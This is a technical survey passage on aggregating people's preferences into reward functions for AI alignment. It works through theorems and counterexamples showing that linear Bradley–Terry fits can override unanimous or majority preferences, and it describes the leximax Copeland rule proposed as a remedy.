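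Fourteen answers are too few to measure a voter's consistency. If some set of weights agrees with every answer a voter gave, doubling those weights always improves the fit, so the best-fitting length is infinite. Such weights always exist when the 14 differences between the compared alternatives are linearly independent, which can easily happen with this many features. Noothigattu and colleagues describe only plain maximum likelihood, which has no finite solution for these voters. The lengths that enter the average, and therefore these voters' influence on it, must then depend partly on when the software stops or on some penalty for large weights.

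Rescaling every vector to length 1, as Baharav and colleagues do, removes this problem but not the conflict with PMC. With all three vectors at length 1, the average is (0.67, 0.33), which makes one passenger worth two pedestrians. The car then spares three pedestrians (total weight 1) rather than one passenger (0.67), although the majority prefers the opposite. Many people would consider that a reasonable compromise. If PMC applied to every possible pair, the car would have to spare one passenger rather than any number of pedestrians, because two of the three voters prefer that. Hollender and Kraiczy question PMC in this setting for a similar reason. If the population consists of two types, the rule must follow whichever type has more than half the votes, so a tiny shift in numbers can replace one type's values entirely with the other's.

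### How often a minority gets its way

Averaging favours the majority even when all voters' vectors have the same length. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study a population of two groups. The members of each group share one vector of length 1, and the differences between outcomes point in all directions equally often. The groups then disagree on a share of pairs proportional to the angle between their vectors, and the minority's share of wins in these disagreements is smaller than its share of the population. Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which minimises squared angles to the voters' vectors instead of squared distances. For a minority of one third, the two methods compare as follows.

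| Angle between the groups | Disputes the minority wins under averaging | Under the angular mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 30% | 33% |
| 150° | 16% | 33% |
| 180° | 0% | 33% |

Baharav and colleagues prove a version for any number of groups. Over many decisions, and with the same assumption about outcomes, each group agrees with the angular mean on at least its population share of all pairs. The angular mean also satisfies PO. If it opposed a direction that every voter favours, reflecting it across the plane perpendicular to that direction would bring it closer to every voter. In practice, the angular mean is hard to compute because it has no known formula and a numerical search may return the wrong vector. When Baharav and colleagues selected voters from the three datasets to create more disagreement, the angular mean gave minorities a substantially fairer share than averaging did.

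Averaging is also easy to manipulate. In the passenger example with vectors of length 1, the two passenger voters can both report (0.87, −0.5), pretending to want pedestrians harmed. These reports exactly cancel the third voter's vector, so the average points in the direction (1, 0), which is what the two voters wanted. Feffer and colleagues prove that in their two-group setting, whenever the groups reach reports that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute.

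### Keeping the models and letting them vote

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), a food-rescue project, used Borda count to combine the fitted models' rankings instead of averaging the models. Noothigattu and colleagues describe the voters as a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees of 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, and the alternatives as hundreds of organisations that could receive a donation. Many voters answered as many as 100 comparisons, and their models predicted about 90% of their choices.

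This method uses only the models' rankings, so vector length has no effect, and the Borda count still guarantees PO for the models. But the method loses the stability of an average, so removing a losing organisation can change which of the others gets the food. With only two options it becomes a majority vote, and in the passenger example it would always spare the passenger. It also requires a fresh vote for every decision, which is easy for a charity with a few dozen voters but impossible for a car with failed brakes.

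## One linear reward function fitted to everyone's comparisons

Developers of reward models usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward function to them. Ge and colleagues proved that if this function is linear, the fit can reverse a unanimous preference, with Bradley–Terry or almost any other convex loss. The averaging used in the Moral Machine prevented such reversals.

### The linear social choice model

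Ge and colleagues call their setting linear social choice. There are m alternatives, each consisting of a prompt and a response and described by d features. Each voter has their own vector of d weights and ranks all m alternatives by the weighted sum of their features. The rule takes the rankings as input, but not the weights, and must return a feasible ranking, meaning one that some weight vector produces without ties. The voters' rankings are all feasible because they also come from weight vectors.

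The model is a simplified picture of a reward model built on a language model. The language model converts a response into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a final layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers. The theory treats the embedding as fixed and studies only the choice of weights. Hollender and Kraiczy, who treat written principles as voters, justify the linear voters by citing the Linear Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that language models encode some high-level concepts roughly as directions in the embedding. They call this a simplifying assumption, and it is at least more plausible for a principle such as harmlessness than for the whole of a person's taste.

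Linearity excludes most rankings. With two features, at most 30 of the 720 possible rankings of six alternatives are feasible. A ranking may be infeasible even if a majority agrees with it on every pair, which is why pairwise majority consistency (PMC) applies only to feasible rankings. Ge and colleagues give an example with three features. Six alternatives sit one unit from the origin along each axis, in both directions, and a seventh sits at (¼, ¼, ¼). Three voters each rank a different one of the six first and the seventh alternative second, so the seventh beats every rival by at least two votes to one. But its score is a quarter of the sum of the three weights, which is always less than the largest weight in absolute value. One of the six scores exactly that largest absolute value, so no linear function can rank the seventh alternative first.

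### The conditions on the loss

The theorem, number 3.1 in the paper, concerns rules that choose the linear reward function with the smallest total loss. Such a rule fails both Pareto optimality (PO) and PMC if its non-negative loss function ℓ meets two conditions:

- Some value of ℓ lies below ℓ(0).
- ℓ is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex.

A convex function is one whose graph never bends downwards, and a strictly convex one also has no straight stretches. The Bradley–Terry loss ln(1 + exp(x)) is strictly convex, as is exp(x). The hinge loss max(0, 1 + x), which machine-learning classifiers often use, has straight stretches but never decreases. The squared loss (1 + x)² is strictly convex but decreases in places, because it penalises a gap between two scores for exceeding 1 as well as for falling short of it. The first condition excludes losses such as max(0, x), for which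 setting every weight to zero gives a total loss of zero, so every ranking counts as optimal.

Strictly convex losses also include some perverse ones, such as (x − 1)², which are smallest when the scores contradict the voter. These losses produce a violation with only one voter and two alternatives. The losses that people use are more interesting.

Both axioms fail even though every voter has ranked every alternative. Real annotators compare only a few pairs each, but Ge and colleagues point out that assuming complete rankings makes the negative result stronger, because missing data can't explain the violation. When each alternative's score can be set freely and rankings are complete, Bradley–Terry violates PMC but satisfies PO, so the failure of PO comes from the features.

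### The counterexample for Bradley–Terry

Suppose three alternatives have the feature vectors a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Two thirds of the voters have the weight vector (1, 1), which gives these alternatives scores of 3, 2 and 0. The other third have (−1, 0), which gives −2, −1 and 0. The first group therefore ranks the alternatives a, b, c, and the second ranks them in the opposite order. A developer with only two written principles, one counted twice as heavily as the other, could face the same profile.

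Since c is at the origin, its score is always 0. Write r for a's score and s for b's. The weights θ₁ = r − s and θ₂ = 2s − r produce any r and s we like, so for these three alternatives a linear fit is as flexible as a fit with free scores. As before, each alternative's predicted wins must then equal its actual wins. Counting per voter, a wins two thirds of its comparisons with b and two thirds with c, while b wins one third against a and two thirds against c. With σ for the logistic curve, this gives

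σ(r − s) + σ(r) = 4/3

σ(s − r) + σ(s) = 1.

Because σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, the second equation says that σ(s) = σ(r − s), so s = r/2. The first then becomes

σ(r/2) + σ(r) = 4/3,

and its solution is r ≈ 0.936. The fitted vector is (r/2, 0), or about (0.47, 0).

This vector gives no weight to the second feature, although two thirds of the voters weight both features equally. The majority places b closer to a than to c, but rankings record only order. The votes split two to one on all three pairs, and the scores that best fit such votes are evenly spaced. Only a vector with no weight on the second feature spaces these three points evenly.

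Now add a near-copy of each alternative:

a′ = a + (−ε, 0), b′ = b + (−ε, 0), c′ = c + (−ε, 2ε),

where ε is a small positive number. The majority's ranking becomes a, a′, b, b′, c′, c and the minority's becomes c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. They agree about one important pair, since everyone prefers c′ to c. But the vector (0.47, 0) gives c′ a score of −0.47ε, which is below c's score of 0.

The copies change the loss a little, so the best-fitting vector moves. With ε = 0.01, minimising the loss over all fifteen pairs gives about (0.456, 0.024).

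| Alternative | Features | Score for majority voters | Score for minority voters | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.936 |
| a′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.931 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.480 |
| b′ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.475 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

The fit still ranks c above c′, although every voter prefers c′, so PO fails. PMC also fails, because the fit does not return the majority's ranking, which is feasible and which either two thirds or all of the voters support on each pair. If each alternative's score could be set independently, the same ballots would put c′ well ahead of c, because c′ wins seven comparisons for every four that c wins.

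With these voters, the reversal occurs for ε up to about 0.07, so the copies don't have to be extremely close. Hollender and Kraiczy note that duplicating a single point gives a version with four alternatives instead of six. One dissenter in a hundred is enough if ε is small enough, because for any majority short of unanimity, the fit to a, b and c is a positive number times (1, 0).

For the other losses, Ge and colleagues argue by continuity. When ε = 0, each copy coincides with its original, and the total loss is four times the loss on a, b and c plus a constant, so the best vectors are the same as for those three alone. Small changes in ε move these vectors only slightly, so a reversal that is strict at them still holds for small ε. The majority required depends on the loss. With the hinge loss it must exceed two thirds, because with a smaller majority any score for b between those of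 c and a fits equally well, and some of the tied vectors rank c′ correctly.

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) simulated the example with ε = 0.01, a 60% majority and noisy answers. The share of runs that violated the axioms rose with the number of comparisons per pair, because the data converge on votes whose best-fitting linear reward function violates both axioms. At 2,000 comparisons per pair, all thirty runs violated both.

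### A slip in the printed proof

The example in the published proof differs slightly from this one. It places c′ at c + (−ε, δε), with δ between 0 and 1, and keeps the majority's vector at (1, 1). A majority voter then gives c′ a score of (δ − 1)ε, which is negative, so two thirds of the voters prefer c to c′. A footnote in the paper gives the score as (1 − δ)ε, which has the wrong sign. With the printed numbers, the voters disagree about c and c′, the fitted function ranks the pair as the majority does, and the ranking of that pair violates neither axiom.

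The theorem still holds. Nasipuri and colleagues remark in a footnote that the proof contains an incorrect weight vector and that correcting it establishes the result. Rawat observes that unanimity requires δ > 1 for voters with the vector (1, 1), and uses δ = 2. This works for Bradley–Terry because the fitted vector puts no weight on the second feature when ε = 0, so moving c′ further along that feature makes the majority voters prefer it without changing the score the fit gives it.

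For some other losses, the fit may put positive weight on the second feature, and the proof then requires a small δ. Alternatively, we can keep δ unchanged and give the majority voters the vector (1, K), with K > 1/δ. They then give c′ the score (Kδ − 1)ε, which is positive, and for small ε they rank everything else as before. The loss depends only on the rankings, so the rest of the proof still holds.

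### Why the fit gives up a unanimous preference

The fitted ranking fails to respect everyone's preference for c′ because of what the loss favours, not because too few rankings are feasible. Each group's own vector produces a feasible ranking that respects this preference, and so does the average of all the voters' vectors, (⅓, ⅔). The average must do so because it lies in the cone of those vectors, whereas the fitted vector lies outside it.

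When scores can be chosen freely, exchanging the scores of c and c′ would lower the loss, which is why PO holds in that case. Here there are only two weights, and choosing them to suit a and b also determines the score of c′. For c′ and c to score equally, the first weight must be twice the second, and the best such vector is about (0.37, 0.185). Compared with the best fit, this vector lowers the loss on the pair c′ and c by about 0.002 per voter but raises the loss on the other pairs by about 0.008, so its total loss is higher.

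The order of c and c′ has little effect on the loss because the fitted vector is short. If every voter belonged to the majority, multiplying the vector (1, 1) by a large number would widen every gap in the right direction and bring the total loss as close to zero as we like. A vector that got any comparison wrong would have a loss of at least ln 2 on that comparison for each voter, so the best fit could not contradict a unanimous vote. With a minority present, some voters disagree whichever way a vector orders a and c, and their loss grows without limit as the gap widens. The fitted vector therefore has a moderate length, about 0.46 in the example. At that length, the scores of c and c′ are almost equal, and the loss on the pair is close to ln 2 whichever scores higher.

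Hollender and Kraiczy isolate this effect in an example with one voter, and so no disagreement, where the weight vector must have length 1. The voter has the vector (0.5, 1), and there are three alternatives, x = (1, 0), y = (0, 0) and z = (−0.01, 0.01). The voter scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.005, so the ranking is x, z, y. The voter's own vector, scaled to length 1, gets all three comparisons right, with a total Bradley–Terry loss of about 1.68. The vector (1, 0) wrongly puts y above z, but its loss is only about 1.32. Its loss is lower because it separates x from each of the others by about 1, more than twice the gap under the voter's scaled vector, and the loss keeps falling as a gap widens even when the order is already right. The unit vector with the lowest loss lies within half a degree of (1, 0) and also ranks y above z, contrary to the voter's ranking.

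They compare the limit on the vector's length to a budget. A comparison gets more of the budget if its two alternatives are far apart, because a small turn of the vector then changes the difference in their rewards a lot. It also gets more if the same direction comes up often. In the six-alternative example, a and c are a hundred times as far apart as c′ and c, and the copies make each of the three disputed comparisons occur four times. Voters would have to compare c′ and c about seven times as often as each other pair before the fit gave the two equal rewards.

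The analogy is loose in one respect. The one-voter example fixes the length of the vector, whereas disagreement only makes the loss rise with length in the directions that voters dispute, by an amount that depends on how evenly they are divided. But the analogy does show that a developer would have to change either the set of comparisons or the rule's freedom to trade one comparison against another. A more flexible reward function is a third possibility, but it is less promising than it sounds.

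### How often trained reward models do this

The theorem shows that for each loss, the rule fails on some profile. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and they do not report how often violations occur in trained reward models.

The reversal in the example is also slight. With these voters, c leads c′ by less than 0.01 whatever the value of ε, so a language model trained on the scores would hardly distinguish the two. The same weights can cause larger errors on responses outside the data. Every voter prefers a new response at (−1, 2) to c, by a full unit on their own scale, but the fitted vector scores it 0.41 below c and predicts that only 40% of voters would choose it over c. This happens even when the data contain only a, b and c, which the fit ranks as the majority does. The copies make the problem appear in the data, where an axiom about observed alternatives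 can detect it.

The necessary condition, disagreement between voters, is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. Leaving out pairs on which all the annotators reported a tie or only a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Differences of taste or interpretation, such as how long an answer should be or what a vague prompt meant, contributed to over three quarters of the disagreements, while annotators' mistakes explained far fewer.

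Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley–Terry reward models on these data, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to see whether reward models are less decisive when people disagree. On 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, they mostly were not. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average winning probability of 0.79. This average cannot show whether the model reversed the annotators' preference, because the response it prefers may not be the one they chose.

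Nasipuri and colleagues came closest to measuring a rate. They used data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements meant to help groups find common ground. Each person in a group of five had ranked four generated statements on a question. The researchers sampled 500 questions at a time, represented each of the 2,000 statements as 768 numbers from a ready-made sentence-embedding model, and fitted one set of weights to all the rankings. For comparison, they also fitted weights with their own optimisation method, which directly penalises reversals of majority and unanimous preferences.

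| Share of pairs that the fitted weights reverse | Linear Bradley–Terry | Penalising reversals directly |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pairs | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Pairs with a majority but no unanimity | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All pairs | 17.51% | 1.39% |

So the violations occur outside constructed examples, in about one unanimous pair in 45. The features didn't force most of these reversals, since other weights on the same features reversed only a fifth as many pairs. The majority figure is ten times larger. This fits the theory, because a narrow majority has less weight in the loss than a unanimous vote, and the fit can reverse it even when each alternative's score can be set freely. These figures count individual pairs, while PMC concerns whole rankings, so the second row is not a rate of PMC violations.

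The 2.24% may not apply to the reward models that developers use. The embedding came from a general-purpose model and stayed fixed, whereas developers normally train the embedding along with the weights. The percentages also appear to be measured on the same comparisons that the weights were fitted to. If so, they don't indicate how either method would treat new statements, and overfitting may partly explain the direct method's very low rates.

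The rate must also depend on the amount of data relative to the number of features. Four statements have three independent score differences, so 500 questions have 1,500, about twice the number of weights (768). With 250 questions there would be only 750 differences, and the weights could in general match any combination of them. The fit would then behave as though every statement had a free score, and it would respect unanimous preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues prove a related result: a linear function of d features can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 alternatives if their features are in general position (roughly, without special alignments). Developers have far more responses than features, so this gives them little reassurance.

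In simulations with 11 voters, 50 alternatives and 25 features, linear Bradley–Terry also reversed more pairs and fell further behind the direct method as the voters' rankings became more scattered.

No one seems to have published the corresponding rate for a fully trained language-model reward model. Datasets like MultiPref contain the unanimous pairs needed to measure it, but a reversed pair in held-out data could be an ordinary prediction error rather than an effect of pooling. To distinguish these, a researcher could train one reward model per principle as well as a pooled one, and count the pairs that all the separate models rank one way and the pooled model ranks the other way.

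## Fitting the reward function to majority verdicts only

A linear Bradley–Terry fit can reverse a unanimous preference because a small gap that everyone agrees on has little effect on the fit compared with larger gaps that voters dispute. Ge and colleagues therefore modified the rule to use majority verdicts instead of individual votes. The modified rule adds ℓ(r(b) − r(a)) once for each pair in which a majority prefers a to b, and picks the linear reward function with the smallest total. Xiao and colleagues' fit to majority verdicts is the same rule with the Bradley–Terry loss and unconstrained scores, and it satisfies both pairwise majority consistency (PMC) and Pareto optimality (PO). With linear rewards, the modified rule satisfies PMC but not PO.

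The change repairs the six-alternative example. Two thirds of its voters have the vector (1, 1), so the majority verdicts match that group's ranking: a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The modified rule returns this ranking, which places c′ above c, as every voter prefers. The other third of the voters no longer influence the result.

### Why a feasible majority ranking always wins

Theorem 3.6 in the paper shows that the modified rule satisfies PMC for any loss ℓ, convex or not, that never decreases and has some value below ℓ(0).

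To prove this, we can subtract a constant from ℓ so that its lower limit is 0, which doesn't change which fit is best. If some weight vector θ produces the majority ranking without ties, then r(b) − r(a) is negative whenever a majority prefers a to b. Multiplying θ by ever larger numbers sends all these differences towards minus infinity, so every term of the loss approaches 0, and so does the total. Any other ranking places some b above an a that a majority prefers to b. The term for that pair is at least ℓ(0), which is positive, and no other term is negative, so the total loss is at least ℓ(0). Therefore only the majority ranking can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 0.

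For Bradley–Terry, ℓ(0) is ln 2, or about 0.69, so a total loss below 0.69 guarantees that the fit agrees with the majority on every pair. Reaching that level can require very large weights. In the six-alternative example, where each copy is about 0.01 from its original, two equal weights must each be about 135, whereas the ordinary fit's weight vector has length 0.46. Developers often stop training early or penalise large weights, and the theorem doesn't cover the resulting fits. Hollender and Kraiczy's example of one voter and a vector of length 1 also applies here, because a lone voter is a majority.

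The theorem also excludes the squared loss (1 + x)², which decreases when x < −1. Suppose a single voter has the vector (5, 1) and ranks four alternatives a = (7, 0), b = (1, 3), c = (0, 7) and d = (0, 0), in that order. The squared loss penalises any gap in score other than 1, including the gap between a and d, which is 35 under the voter's own vector. The vector that minimises the loss is about (0.198, 0.071). It gives b a score of 0.41 and c a score of 0.50, which reverses the voter's preference between them.

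### Majority rankings that no linear function can produce

PMC does not apply when the majority ranking is infeasible, as in Ge and colleagues' seven-alternative example. The alternatives are the points one unit along each axis (A, B and C), the opposite points (−A, −B and −C), and z = (¼, ¼, ¼). A's score is the weight on the first feature, and −A's is minus that weight.

| Voter's vector | Ranking |
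|---|---|
| (1, 0.2, 0.1) | A, z, B, C, −C, −B, −A |
| (0.2, 1, 0.1) | B, z, A, C, −C, −A, −B |
| (0.2, 0.1, 1) | C, z, A, B, −B, −A, −C |

The majorities here don't form a cycle. For every pair, at least two of the three voters agree with the ranking z, A, B, C, −C, −B, −A. But as before, no linear function can put z first.

Nasipuri and colleagues give a general test for this. For each majority preference, subtract the loser's features from the winner's. A linear function that respects all the majorities exists unless some non-negative multiples of these differences, not all zero, add up to zero. In the example, take 8 times each of the differences for z over A, z over B and z over C, and add the differences for A over −A, B over −B and C over −C. For any linear r, the corresponding sum of score gaps is

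8[3r(z) − r(A) − r(B) − r(C)] + 2[r(A) + r(B) + r(C)] = 0,

because r(z) is a quarter of r(A) + r(B) + r(C). If r respected all six majorities, every gap would be positive and the sum could not be zero. A linear program can search for such multiples in a real dataset.

Hollender and Kraiczy define PMC without the exception for infeasible rankings. Under their definition, this example would show that no linear rule satisfies PMC, and Theorem 3.6 would be false.

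### Nine alternatives and five voters

Theorem 3.7 states that every majority-only rule that has to return a feasible ranking fails PO. This covers the modified fit with any loss, as long as the rule breaks ties between equally good rankings using only the majorities.

Ge and colleagues call the result unfortunate because a majority-only rule that satisfied PO would also satisfy PMC. If the majority ranking is feasible, such a rule gives the same output for the actual profile as for one in which every voter submits that ranking. PO requires the output in the second case to be that ranking, so the rule must also return it in the first.

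The counterexample has four features. The alternatives are A, B, C and D, one unit along each axis, their opposites, and z = (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5). The majorities are as follows:

- z beats all eight others.
- Each of A, B, C and D beats each of the four opposites.
- A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A.
- The opposites have the reverse results among themselves, so that −B beats −A, for example.

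The score of z is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, so it is at most four fifths of the largest absolute value among the weights. Some other alternative has a score equal to that largest absolute value. Every feasible ranking therefore puts some alternative above z, and a majority-only rule has to choose which one using only the list of majorities.

Suppose it puts A above z. These five voters produce the majorities listed above:

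| Voters | Vector | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 1, 0.2, 0.1) | B, z, A, C, D, −D, −C, −A, −B |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.2, 1, 0.1) | C, z, A, B, D, −D, −B, −A, −C |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.3, 1, 0.2) | C, z, B, D, A, −A, −D, −B, −C |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 1) | D, z, A, B, C, −C, −B, −A, −D |

Each voter gives z a score of 0.32, just above the 0.3 for the alternative in third place. All six results among A, B, C and D are 3 to 2. For example, A ranks above B on the second ballot and the last two, and D ranks above A on the third ballot and the last two. The opposites appear in reverse order on every ballot, so their results are also reversed. Against z, B gets one vote, C and D get two each, and the opposites get none.

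All five voters also prefer z to A, because each ranks z second and none ranks A first. Yet the rule puts A above z.

If the rule ranks something else above z, its flaw shows with a different set of voters. The next table lists only each ballot's order of A, B, C and D. As before, z comes second and the opposites follow in reverse order, so every voter prefers z to whichever of the four is never ranked first.

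| Alternative above z | Ballots in the original construction | Ballots if A beats D instead |
|---|---|---|
| A | BACD, CABD, CBDA, DABC twice | BACD twice, CABD twice, DABC |
| B | ABCD twice, CBDA twice, DABC | ABCD twice, CABD twice, DABC |
| C | ABCD twice, BCDA twice, DABC | ABCD twice, BACD twice, DABC |
| D | ABCD twice, BDAC twice, CDAB | ABCD twice, BACD twice, CABD |

If the rule puts one of the opposites above z, any of these profiles is a counterexample, since every voter ranks z above all the opposites.

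The last column corrects a slip in the paper. Ge and colleagues say that their construction has a majority ranking that isn't feasible, but D's victory over A completes a cycle, so there is no majority ranking. If A beats D instead, the majority ranking is z, A, B, C, D, −D, −C, −B, −A, and the same proof works with the ballots in the last column. The failure therefore doesn't depend on a majority cycle.

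In this second version, the modified Bradley–Terry fit gives A the highest score of A, B, C and D, because A beats the other three and all four have the same results against everything else. The average score of the four is positive because they beat their opposites. Since z scores only four fifths of that average, it is below A. With two BACD ballots, two CABD ballots and one DABC ballot, the fit reverses a unanimous preference.

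Three features would not be enough for ballots of this kind. If A was never first, B or C would be first on every ballot, so one of them would be above A on at least half of the ballots and A could not beat both. A cycle among the three doesn't help either. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, and A was never first. Every ballot with A above B would then start with C. Those ballots would be a majority, so C would beat B, which contradicts B beating C.

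### Why Copeland succeeds when all rankings are allowed

A rule that may return any ranking can satisfy PO without knowing which preferences are unanimous. An alternative a covers b if a beats b by majority and also beats everything that b beats. The Copeland rule ranks alternatives by their number of majority victories, so it puts each alternative above all those it covers. If every voter prefers a to b, then a covers b, so the Copeland rule satisfies PO.

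Some of these precautions are unnecessary, since a can cover b without every voter preferring a to b. But they can't be identified from majority verdicts alone. In *A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality*, Brandt, Geist and Harrenstein (2016) prove that an observer who knows only the majorities can be sure an alternative is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other alternative is preferred to it by every voter, exactly when nothing covers it. For any covered alternative, there is a profile with the same majorities in which every voter prefers the same other alternative to it.

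In the nine-alternative construction, z beats every other alternative and therefore covers them all. The only safe choice is to rank z first, as Copeland would, but no linear function can.

Brandt and colleagues allow voters to hold any ranking. Under that assumption, every possible pattern of majorities arises from some profile, by a 1953 theorem of McGarvey described in *What majority decisions are possible*. Linear voters can't produce every pattern. With one feature, for example, they have only two opposite rankings to choose from, so their majorities never form a cycle. Ge and colleagues therefore had to construct their profiles explicitly and check that each ballot comes from a weight vector.

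### What else the rule needs to know

The rule needs the direction of each majority and whether it is unanimous, but not the exact size of the majorities that aren't. In the five-voter profile printed in full, z beats A by 5 to 0 and D by 3 to 2. A rule with this information could return the ranking submitted by the two voters who put D first, which is feasible and, like any ballot, respects every unanimous preference.

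Having data on which preferences are unanimous isn't enough to satisfy Pareto optimality (PO). The ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit uses the full vote counts, which include every unanimous result, but still violates PO because it trades those results off against others. The rule must also treat unanimous preferences as binding. Leximax Copeland subject to PO, Ge and colleagues' repaired version of the Copeland rule, does this.

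When a feasible majority ranking exists, the modified fit returns it and so satisfies PO, because a majority ranking agrees with every unanimous preference. The fit can violate PO when no such ranking exists. This makes the guarantee of limited use for a reward model, because almost all rankings are infeasible when there are far more responses than features.

Nasipuri and colleagues' experiment on the Habermas Machine data gives some idea of how often a majority-only method violates PO in practice. The loss their method minimises includes a majority-based hinge loss. A majority pair adds nothing to this hinge loss once its score gap reaches a small margin, and otherwise adds the shortfall. The method drops some majority pairs to break cycles, but it chooses them by counting majority defeats, and it gives unanimous pairs no extra weight. It therefore uses only the majorities, so by Theorem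 3.7 its linear weights must violate PO on some profile.

On those data it reversed about a fifth as many unanimous pairs as linear Bradley–Terry fitted to every vote. A majority-only method can therefore reverse fewer unanimous pairs than a fit that uses every vote, although neither guarantees PO. The two methods also differ in their loss functions and their limits on the weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding the vote counts.

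## Adding unanimity as a constraint: the leximax Copeland rule

Ge and colleagues designed leximax Copeland subject to PO, or LCPO, to satisfy both PO and PMC with linear rewards. It uses majority victories to choose among the rankings that respect every unanimous preference.

An alternative's Copeland score is the number of other alternatives it beats by majority. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that many prominent alignment projects already fit Bradley–Terry to majority verdicts. This ranks alternatives by Copeland score when the fitted scores are unconstrained. With linear rewards, the Copeland ranking may be infeasible, so LCPO follows it as closely as possible, starting from the top.

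### Filling the ranking from the top

The rule first lists every pair of alternatives on which all voters agree. For each position in turn, it then goes through the unplaced alternatives in order of Copeland score, breaking ties arbitrarily. It places the first one that some weight vector can rank below every alternative already placed and above all the others, while respecting every unanimous preference.

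Each check is a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. The program looks for a weight vector θ such that

θ·x(a) ≥ θ·x(b) + 1 for every required preference of a over b,

where x(a) is the feature vector of a. The required preferences are the unanimous ones, the order of the alternatives already placed, and the candidate's position between those and the rest. The 1 excludes ties. It doesn't exclude any strict ranking, because multiplying θ by a large enough number widens every gap to at least 1.

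With m alternatives, the first position needs at most m checks, the second at most m − 1, and so on, so the total is at most m(m + 1)/2.

### An example with five alternatives

A smaller example, similar to the nine-alternative one in the previous section, needs only three features. Its alternatives are A at (4, 0, 0), B at (0, 4, 0), C at (0, 0, 4), D at the origin and z at (1, 1, 1). For any weights, z's score is the average of the other four scores, so z can never come first.

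| Voters | Vector | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.5, 3, 0.25) | B, z, A, C, D |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.25, 3) | C, z, A, B, D |
| 1 | (−2.5, −2.75, −3) | D, z, A, B, C |

The Copeland scores are 4 for z, 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D. The only unanimous preference is for z over A.

The rule first tries z for the first position. This check fails because the program requires z to score at least 1 more than each of the others, and therefore at least 1 more than their average, which is z's own score. A also fails, because it would have to score above z while z scores above A. B passes, for example with the vector (0, 1, 0), which gives B a score of 4, z a score of 1 and the others 0. After that, z, A and C each pass at the first attempt, and D takes the last place. The resulting ranking is B, z, A, C, D, after six of a possible fifteen checks.

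Without the unanimity constraint, A would have passed the second check, and the rule would have returned A, z, B, C, D. This ranking puts A above z even though all five voters prefer z. The unconstrained version, plain leximax Copeland, uses only the majorities, so the impossibility for majority-only rules applies to it.

### What the rule guarantees

LCPO satisfies PO by construction, as long as some ranking meets all the constraints. Such a ranking always exists in the linear model, because every voter's own ranking is feasible and agrees with every unanimous preference.

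The rule also satisfies PMC. Suppose the majority preferences form a feasible ranking. Its top alternative beats m − 1 others, the next beats m − 2, and so on down to 0, so the Copeland scores reproduce that ranking. The ranking also respects every unanimous preference, so the first check succeeds at every position and the rule returns it.

Majority consistency requires the rule to rank an alternative first if more than half of the voters do. Such an alternative beats all the others, so the rule tries it first. The check succeeds because at least one voter ranks it first, and that voter's ballot meets every constraint. However, the rule doesn't always rank a Condorcet winner first. In the example, z beats each rival by majority, but no voter ranks it first and no linear function can.

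Winner monotonicity requires that if a comes first in the result, and some voter then moves a up without reordering anything else, a still comes first. The proof compares the alternatives that could overtake a before and after the move:

- The move can only raise a's Copeland score and lower the others', so no new alternative gets ahead of a in the order of checking.
- No alternative was unanimously preferred to a, since a came first, and moving a up can't create such a preference.
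- The only new constraints say that a must rank above something. Rankings with a on top satisfy these automatically, while other rankings may not, so an alternative that failed the check for first place before the move still fails it.

This guarantee covers fewer changes of mind than it seems to. In the example, a voter who ranks B, z, A, C, D can't move z to the top, because no weight vector would produce that ballot. A voter whose values change also tends to reorder several alternatives at once, since they share features. Winner monotonicity doesn't cover such a change, nor does it protect an alternative in second place or lower.

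### Merging groups of voters

LCPO violates separability. Ge and colleagues show this with seven alternatives whose features allow every ranking, so LCPO orders them by Copeland score. LCPO returns the ranking a, b, c, d, e, f, g for a group of five voters and for another group of three, but it ranks b above a when the groups merge.

| | Victories of a | Victories of b |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 5 | 4 |
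| Second group | 6 | 5 |
| Merged | 5 | 6 |

In the first group, b beats a by 4 to 1 but loses to f and g by 3 to 2 each. A Copeland score ignores these margins, so b ends up one victory behind. Adding the second group's votes turns the two narrow losses into victories, while b keeps its lead over a. The reversal is defensible because the first group's ranking did not reflect how strong b was. But a developer who found that two pools of annotators agreed when checked separately could still get a different ranking from the combined data.

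### Ties, and alternatives that nobody compared

Copeland scores often tie when majorities form a cycle. In a cycle of three, each alternative has one victory. *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) simulated elections with 75 voters and random preferences, and kept 10,000 elections with majority cycles for each number of candidates. Copeland produced ties in all 10,000 with three or four candidates, in 8,656 with five, and in 5,041 with ten. The essay concludes that any tie-breaker would be used so often that it would amount to a different voting system. Real preferences are less scattered than random ones, so cycles should be rarer in real elections, but the objection holds whenever they occur.

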